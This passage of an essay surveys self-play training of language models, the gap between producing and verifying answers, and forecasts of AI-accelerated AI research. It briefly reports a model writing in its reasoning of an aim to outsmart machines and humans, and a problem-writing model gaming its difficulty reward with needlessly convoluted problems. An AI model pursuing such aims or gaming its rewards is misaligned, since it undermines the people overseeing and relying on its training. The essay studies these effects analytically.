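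The transformer that Feng and colleagues trained on matrices was no better at recognising correct answers than at producing them. The answers to which it assigned the highest probability were correct no more often than its first ones, so its outputs were useful for training only with an outside verifier.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in several families of language models. With some marking methods, the gap grew steadily with the computing used to pre-train the model, after adjusting for each model's remaining room to improve. On factual questions there was almost no gap, since a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. When they repeated the cycle of answering, marking and training, the gains mostly ran out within a few rounds.

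### Learning from agreement

A model can also judge its own answers by their agreement, answering a question many times and training on the most common answer. This is a form of self-distillation, in which the same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher has an advantage such as more attempts or more time. AlphaGo Zero's network learned in much the same way, from its own output combined with search. Agreement is a weaker advantage than search because it adds no information from outside the model.

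On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model answers each question with either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. It is right 60% of the time on 70 of the questions and 40% of the time on the other 30. Training it on its most common answer to each question makes it always right on the 70 and always wrong on the 30.

| Version of the model | Average score on one try | At least one right answer in ten tries |
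|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54% | 99.8% |
| Trained on its most common answers | 70% | 70% |
| Trained on answers a verifier accepted | 100% | 100% |

The model's score on a single try has risen by 16 points without outside help. But it can no longer solve the other 30 questions, and its votes are now all unanimous, so another round would change nothing. Real training is less extreme, but *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes a similar stopping point in self-play, where further training behaves like self-distillation once the model has learned what it can from its own problems.

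### A model that writes its own problems

If a model runs out of useful problems, it can write more. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model both propose programming problems and solve them, with Python as the verifier. Each problem consists of a program p, an input i and the output o that the program gives for that input. One round works roughly like this:

1. Show the model some of its earlier problems and have it write a different one, consisting of p and i.
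2. Run p on i twice. Discard the problem if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise the output is o, and the problem goes into a store.
3. Hide one part of the problem and have the same model work it out. It may have to predict o, find an input that produces o, or write p from several examples of inputs and outputs.
4. Run Python to check the answer. The solver's reward is 1 if it is correct, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted answers.
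5. Estimate the share r of attempts that succeed. The proposer's reward is 1 − r, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.
6. Adjust the model's weights using both rewards, and go back to step 1.

Zhao and colleagues gave the model only one problem, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. They tested the trained models on three public collections of coding problems and six of mathematics problems. Each figure below is the average of the coding and mathematics scores.

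| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 16.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1% | 53.3% |

The larger Qwen models gained more. On tests close to the training problems, the 3B model levelled off around 200 training steps, while the 7B and 14B models kept improving.

Zhao and colleagues report that the 7B model beat the previous best of its size by 1.8 points, although that model had trained on 57,000 human-curated problems. But the two started from different versions of Qwen. When Absolute Zero started from the same plain version as its rival, it scored 46.8%, about the same as Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the 7B model (46.7%), while the rival scored 48.6%. On Llama, too, training on human problems worked slightly better. Self-written problems therefore seem nearly as good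 as human ones, which is impressive for a method that needs no collection of problems.

Most of the improvement came from practising on problems that Python could check, rather than from learning to propose better ones. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, starting with the plain 7B model, it gained 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 when they trained the proposer too.

With Absolute Zero, people also no longer choose what a model practises, which may be a drawback. Zhao and colleagues found that the Llama version occasionally wrote worrying things while reasoning, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and say that such systems still need oversight.

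### Self-play without an outside verifier

R-Zero also removes the Python check. A challenger writes questions, a solver answers each one several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues report in *R-Zero* (2025) that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning. But as the questions got harder, the share of training answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% by the third round, so the solver was training on more of its own mistakes.

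According to *R-Diverse* (2026), training of this kind often becomes unsustainable and may collapse after early gains. It attributes part of the problem to questions that look more varied than they are. The challenger has to vary its questions within a batch but can repeat them in later ones. The usual measures of variety also compare wording, so a question about filling a bath and one about painting a fence may count as different even if both need the same calculation. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) tries to prevent this drift by giving the challenger a few human examples and mixing human questions of medium difficulty into the solver's training.

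*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separates two jobs that a verifier can do: deciding which self-written problems enter training and scoring the answers. Strict control over which problems entered kept training stable with every reward tested, even one based only on the solver's agreement with itself. Without that control, no reward kept training stable, including accurate ones. When the solver learned from its own agreement, giving the proposer access to correct answers made collapse faster, because the clean problems it produced led the solver to agree on wrong answers sooner. Training has to be stable to run for long, but stability doesn't guarantee that the model improves.

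Smaller models also seem to stop improving sooner. *Tool-R0* (2026) used self-play to teach models to use software tools and extended training to five rounds. Accuracy rose quickly after the first round. In the smaller models it typically peaked around the third, then levelled off or fell slightly, while the 3B model was still improving at the end. A model trained by self-play and then on human data did better than one with either kind of training alone.

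Other successors move further away from tasks with exact answers. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver, and *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing. The more a method relies on the model's own judgement, the more its progress depends on the generation-verification gap.

### How the problem writer cheats

Even an exact verifier doesn't keep self-play going indefinitely. Absolute Zero gives its proposer a reward of 1 − r, where r is the fraction of attempts in which the solver succeeds. A problem solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, while one solved in half of them earns 0.5. Zhao and colleagues wanted problems of moderate difficulty, but this formula gives the highest reward to problems that are almost impossible, and the proposer can make a problem harder by making it needlessly complicated.

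Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, when they trained for much longer than earlier projects. They used DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They gave it 3,323 theorems to prove, with eight attempts at each per round. For each theorem it had not yet proved, another copy of the model, called the Conjecturer, wrote a simpler related one to practise on. When the Conjecturer was rewarded only for difficulty, its statements grew long and messy. Over 80% of them eventually had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", and they no longer helped with the original theorems.

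Bailey and colleagues fixed this with a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each new problem on its clarity and its relevance to the original theorem. The Conjecturer's difficulty reward is multiplied by the Guide's score, so a hard but useless problem gets little reward. The method also had outside help. Bailey and colleagues read problems from a long test run and adjusted the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they saw. They also used 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini to teach the Guide to format its scores.

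For comparison, Bailey and colleagues trained the same model only on its own correct proofs of the original theorems. Self-play with the Guide passed the estimated ceiling of this simpler method in fewer than 80 rounds, and the estimated ceiling for self-play was 7% higher. After 200 rounds of self-play, the small model had proved more of the theorems than DeepSeek's 671B model, which has nearly 100 times as many weights, proved in four attempts. However, this comparison favours the small model, because its total includes every theorem it had proved at any point, and 200 rounds gave it about 1,600 attempts at each one.

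### New ability or better use of an old one

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before or only makes it more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, which they call sharpening. Absolute Zero's results fit both accounts. The 7B Coder model trained only on programming problems, yet its mathematics average rose by 15.2 points. It must already have had the mathematical knowledge, since the programming problems did not include theorems, but it could have learned the habit of working through a problem carefully during training.

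The usual test compares one try with many. If a model solves a problem with probability p, and its tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Sharpening should raise pass@1 but leave pass@k about the same or lower for large k, as in the invented test above. New ability should raise both. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared language models before and after training on checked answers. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them with enough tries. Distillation from a stronger teacher did extend what a model could solve. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* describes a similar finding from 2024, in which single-try accuracy rose but outputs became less varied and performance on unfamiliar problems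 declined.

Lucky guesses can distort such comparisons. Answers on AIME, an American maths exam, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked some of the reasoning by hand. Lean proofs avoid this problem because a correct final answer doesn't count without a valid proof.

There is also evidence that training can give a model new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on more varied problems than usual. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. Bailey and colleagues found that their self-play method proved more theorems than sampling many proofs in parallel. As their model got closer to proving a theorem, it also practised on more of the problems written for that theorem, which fits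 the idea that easier problems serve as stepping stones.

I think much of the disagreement is about how rare a solution has to be before producing it reliably counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited tries it could in principle solve anything. Suppose a model finds a proof once in 10,000 tries. A test with 256 tries would detect this only 2.5% of the time. If training raises the rate to one in ten, someone using the model can get a proof that was previously out of practical reach. Self-improvement then depends on whether the model can use that proof to reach another one that was just as rare. Self-play might keep this going if it supplies useful new problems, but sharpening on a fixed set of problems can't do so for long.

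### Experience the model chooses for itself

Agents can also learn by acting in an environment, without anyone writing problems for them. An agent working in a terminal gets back error messages, files and logs, but most training methods use only whether it completed the task. *ECHO*, by Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, also uses the terminal's responses as training material, so the agent learns what its commands do even when it fails the task.

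Induction Labs, a company working with the researcher David Li, let a model choose what to explore. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), this method reached up to five times more diverse terminal states. A terminal world model trained on the resulting data, with no human-supervised data at that stage, outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out terminal benchmark.

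This is strong evidence that a model can find useful training data for itself, at least where the environment provides the right answers. The terminal shows the actual result of every command the model tries, so each prediction can be checked exactly. But the world model only predicts the terminal's behaviour, which is different from completing tasks in it. The result is also another case of a specialist beating a generalist. It would count as self-improvement only if the world model helped train an agent that explored better than the original.

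Ornith, which develops a family of open models, combines several of these ideas in a training loop (Ornith, 2026). Its general model proposes tasks, builds the software scaffolding for each one and attempts to solve them. The largest version of Ornith-1.5 scores 86.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in the terminal, compared with 85.0 for Claude Opus 4.8. On DeepSWE, a programming test, it scores 56.0, compared with 59.0 for Opus. These scores are for finished models, so they don't show how much the loop contributed, which would require comparing the same model before and after each round.

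### What board games make easier

Go's rules determine who won, and they also keep practice relevant. Every self-play game is a game of Go, so getting better at winning those games usually means getting better at the task itself. Lean can verify that a proof is correct but can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving, so Bailey and colleagues needed the Guide to judge that.

Self-play in Go also adjusts difficulty automatically, because the opponent improves along with the program. AlphaZero never had to invent a new game to keep learning. When a language model writes its own training problems, the problem writer has to find the right difficulty and is rewarded for doing so, and it can exploit that reward. Even in Go, self-play can leave blind spots, as KataGo's trouble with large ring-shaped groups of stones showed.

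AI research also has a verifier, since an experiment either improves the test score or doesn't, but this verifier is much slower. The version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for three days learned from 4.9 million games. Running that many five-minute training experiments would take one GPU about 47 years, or 1,000 GPUs about 17 days. Large AI companies could afford this, but five-minute experiments can't show which changes will help a model that trains for months.

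## What success at this task tells forecasters

When a general model trains a Go program that beats an older one, some people conclude that AI will soon speed up its own development. For that to follow, four more things have to be true:

1. The skill transfers, so that an agent that improves a small network in short trials can also improve the training of the largest models.
2. Agents can choose research directions and tell when to abandon one.
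3. The experiments are affordable, so that faster researchers don't spend their time waiting for chips.
4. Gains don't run out faster than researchers make them.

A Go project provides some evidence on the first two steps. Karpathy's agent found changes that also worked on a larger model, but a method from Anthropic's agents brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4, and Jang found Claude weak at picking the next experiment. A Go project reveals almost nothing about what frontier experiments cost or how quickly good ideas run out, so forecasters need other evidence for those steps.

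### When gains speed up further gains

Forecasters often analyse the fourth step with a model that economists use for research in general. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a given amount of hardware. It grows at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × R^λ

R is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

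Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good then supplies twice as much research effort, so R is proportional to A. Dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate ∝ A^(−β) × A^λ = A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). With β = 1, progress speeds up if λ is above 1 and slows down if it is below. For λ = 1.2 the factor is 2^0.2, so growth gets about 15% faster with each doubling. For λ = 0.7 it is 2^(−0.3), so growth gets about 19% slower. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones look like this:

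| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 7.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 14 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 39 months |
| All ten together | 2.9 years | 5 years | 15 years |

With λ = 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that even an infinite number of them would take less than four years. Real software would reach a limit on its efficiency, which the model leaves out. With λ = 0.7, software still becomes a thousand times better, but it takes 15 years. The two cases are hard to tell apart early on, because the length of the second doubling differs by only about two months.

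The result here depends only on the difference between λ and β, so λ = 0.8 with β = 0.6 gives the same 15%. This matters because a λ above 1 may seem strange, since it means that doubling the effort more than doubles the progress.

The current pace of research is hard to interpret because AI doesn't yet do all of it. Research speeds up while AI takes over tasks from people, even if λ is well below β. Once AI does all the tasks, that source of acceleration is gone, and progress could start to slow.

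### Research speed at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the current pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

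The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

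The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could argue this.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

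Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

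In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold.

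On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and it probably relies on much of the same data as METR's report. Forecasters who treat the two as independent evidence will revise their forecasts too much.

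### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

The main objection to extrapolating this acceleration is that ideas need testing. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that engineers who can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days still need cluster time, power and clean data to find out whether the idea works. If experiments that nobody can shorten take up half of a project's time, even infinitely fast researchers can only double its pace.

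Most forecasters use a less strict model, in which extra labour partly makes up for a shortage of computing. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, so software progress is proportional to the square root of each. This allows a rough estimate of how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled:

1. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms provided half of the earlier growth and compute still grows at the old rate, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If they provided two-thirds, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast.
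2. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. With the square-root rule, labour then has to be 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12, surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate. But people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up, and Cotra's estimate could be far too high or far too low.

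Tadepalli thinks that the company's computing deserves more of the credit. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers ten times as productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them ten times the computing for experiments, since otherwise most of their new ideas would go untested. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and computing for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for computing. METR was confident that training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but experiments have a separate computing budget.

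This argument assumes that Anthropic could expand that budget at a constant cost per chip. If each extra chip cost more than the last, Anthropic would have bought fewer of them, and AI would deserve more of the credit. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The summary also quotes an Anthropic researcher who felt limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

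How much credit goes to AI labour and how much to extra computing matters for what happens next, even if AI's help was the reason to buy the computing. Under Greenblatt's formula, tenfold labour with tenfold computing makes software progress ten times as fast, while tenfold labour alone makes it only 3.5 times as fast. In the growth model, if computing for experiments is fixed and only labour grows with A, an exponent of 1.2 becomes 0.55 × 1.2, or 0.66. Growth then gets 21% slower with each doubling of A instead of 15% faster.

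A good reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need, because a small model can reach the same level with less. If experiments benefit as much as everything else, the effective supply of computing rises with A and the exponent goes back to 1.2. AI with better judgement would also waste fewer runs. But the reply works only if researchers can use small experiments to learn what will help at full scale, which is the first of the four steps. An experiment that has to use a tenth of the company's chips will still need a tenth of them when frontier models improve.

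METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is compatible with Tadepalli's argument if Anthropic can keep adding computing power during that year. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates its computing power, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee the agents. Several years of detailed allocation figures would help settle this dispute more than another model of it would.

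Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Better research can therefore improve models a great deal without larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even a model with a modest final training run may have required a very large number of experiments.

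### Longer tasks and weaker judgement

METR also measures what public models can do by themselves. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

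A three-month research project is about 500 hours of work. At the current rate, the 4.2 doublings from 27 hours to 500 would take about 15 months, until early 2028. In August 2025, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* estimated that AI would match people on months-long research projects in "under a decade" if trends held. But the extrapolation covers only tasks with clear answers, and completing half of them isn't enough to run a laboratory.

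The results are worse where an agent has to exercise judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, links this to the difficulty of applying reinforcement learning when success is vague or, as with a new research direction, slow to confirm. Similarly, the three measures that showed acceleration in Epoch AI's analysis were mostly about programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

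Jang noticed the same weakness in Claude, and it has now appeared in later models doing different work. But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. The weakness is therefore a reason to expect a delay, but only weak evidence that AI will never choose good research directions.

### Two forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made one of the largest recent changes to a published forecast. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened its timelines only slightly. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers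 without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

METR's report was their main reason. They calculate from it that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, and even their most aggressive model in August had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They then used several methods to predict when the superhuman researcher will arrive:

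| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

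The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on data from one company. Their full model predicts a later date when it must also match an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026. The 1.7 speed-up depends on METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of the increase from 1 to 1.9. If that share is only 44%, as in Tadepalli's calculation, AI adds 0.4 and the speed-up from AI is 1.4. That would still be a large effect, but much closer to their August model's prediction.

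Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh published on 27 November 2026. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil had earlier argued publicly for a longer wait, for two main reasons. The first is that research needs more computing and data as well as more researchers, so automating the researchers speeds it up less than one might think. The second is that much of the economy depends on abilities that coding and mathematics don't require.

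Erdil's 2040 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 are dates for different events, because full automation covers far more work than AI research does. They disagree more clearly about when AI will beat top experts. The project gives at least a 35% chance by the end of 2027, while Erdil gives 20% by the end of 2028. Much of that gap comes from disagreement about the third and fourth steps of the inference, and a Go match provides no evidence about either step.

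### How much a narrow success adds

A result is strong evidence for a forecast if it is much more likely when the forecast is true than when it is false. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI research will or won't speed up sharply within two years. With invented probabilities, an easy test and a hard one would change that 50% as follows:

| Test | Chance of success if research will speed up | Chance of success if it won't | New estimate after success | New estimate after failure |
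|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent beats an old Go program with KataGo's help | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| An agent beats specialists at a new game without help | 60% | 15% | 80% | 32% |

Success on the easy test hardly changes the estimate, because a competent coding agent would probably pass it either way. Failure would change it more, because it would show that agents lack a skill most forecasters assume they have.

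AutoGo is close to the first row, and forecasters now have better evidence than AutoGo. The work at Anthropic that METR examined includes writing training code and running experiments, which Claude also did for Jang. Someone who already knows how fast that work is going learns little more from a win over a KataGo network. The agents that post-train language models also do work that is closer to frontier research than training a Go program is.

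Narrow tasks have one big advantage over evidence from inside companies, because a public match with published code needs no redactions and its organisers can control how much help the agent gets. This makes narrow tasks most useful for the second step, on choosing research directions, where METR's public results cover only a few tasks.

### A better question for forecasters

A useful forecasting question would remove the help that makes earlier wins hard to interpret. An independent panel could invent a board game, keep it secret and pay a few specialists to build a program for it over three months. It could then ask:

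*Before 2028, will a general model that receives only the rules of this game and 3,000 H100-hours train a program that scores at least 55% in 1,000 games against the specialists' program?*

The Stratego program Ataraxos took about 3,100 H100-hours to train, so the budget is realistic for a difficult game. The specialists would get the same amount. If the games are independent, a score of 55% in 1,000 games is about three standard errors above an even result, but it is a lead of only 35 Elo points.

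| Condition | What the panel does | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed predecessor | Freezes the specialists' program, its hardware and its thinking time before the agent starts | Choosing a weak opponent or favourable settings |
| Fixed compute | Counts failed and exploratory runs, and caps spending on the general model itself | Reporting only the final run |
| No games or weights | Keeps the specialists' program away from the agent until the match | Copying it, or training only to exploit it |
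| No human direction | Gives one prompt, answers no questions and requires success in three of five attempts | Human choice of experiments, or one lucky run |
| Unfamiliar task | Invents the game after the general model's training ends | Following a published recipe for that game |

What success shows also depends on the game. If it is much like Go, an agent can win by applying AlphaZero's published method with good engineering. If it has hidden information or a third player, that method would fail or work badly, and the agent would have to notice this and find another approach. The panel should also play the new program against several weaker ones to check for a blind spot like KataGo's.

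A win would formally earn Grade 4 on the four-grade scale, because the specialists' program would be the best one for its game. That program would still be a much easier target than Stockfish.

The panel could get some evidence on the fourth step by repeating the contest with each new general model. The agent would have to match the previous winner using as few H100-hours as possible, again without seeing its code or games. The number of hours measures the same kind of efficiency as A in the growth model. If successive models need 3,000, 1,500 and 750 hours, the gains are steady, at least for this game. A sequence of 3,000, 1,500 and 1,300 would mean the gains are shrinking, even though the models are getting better.
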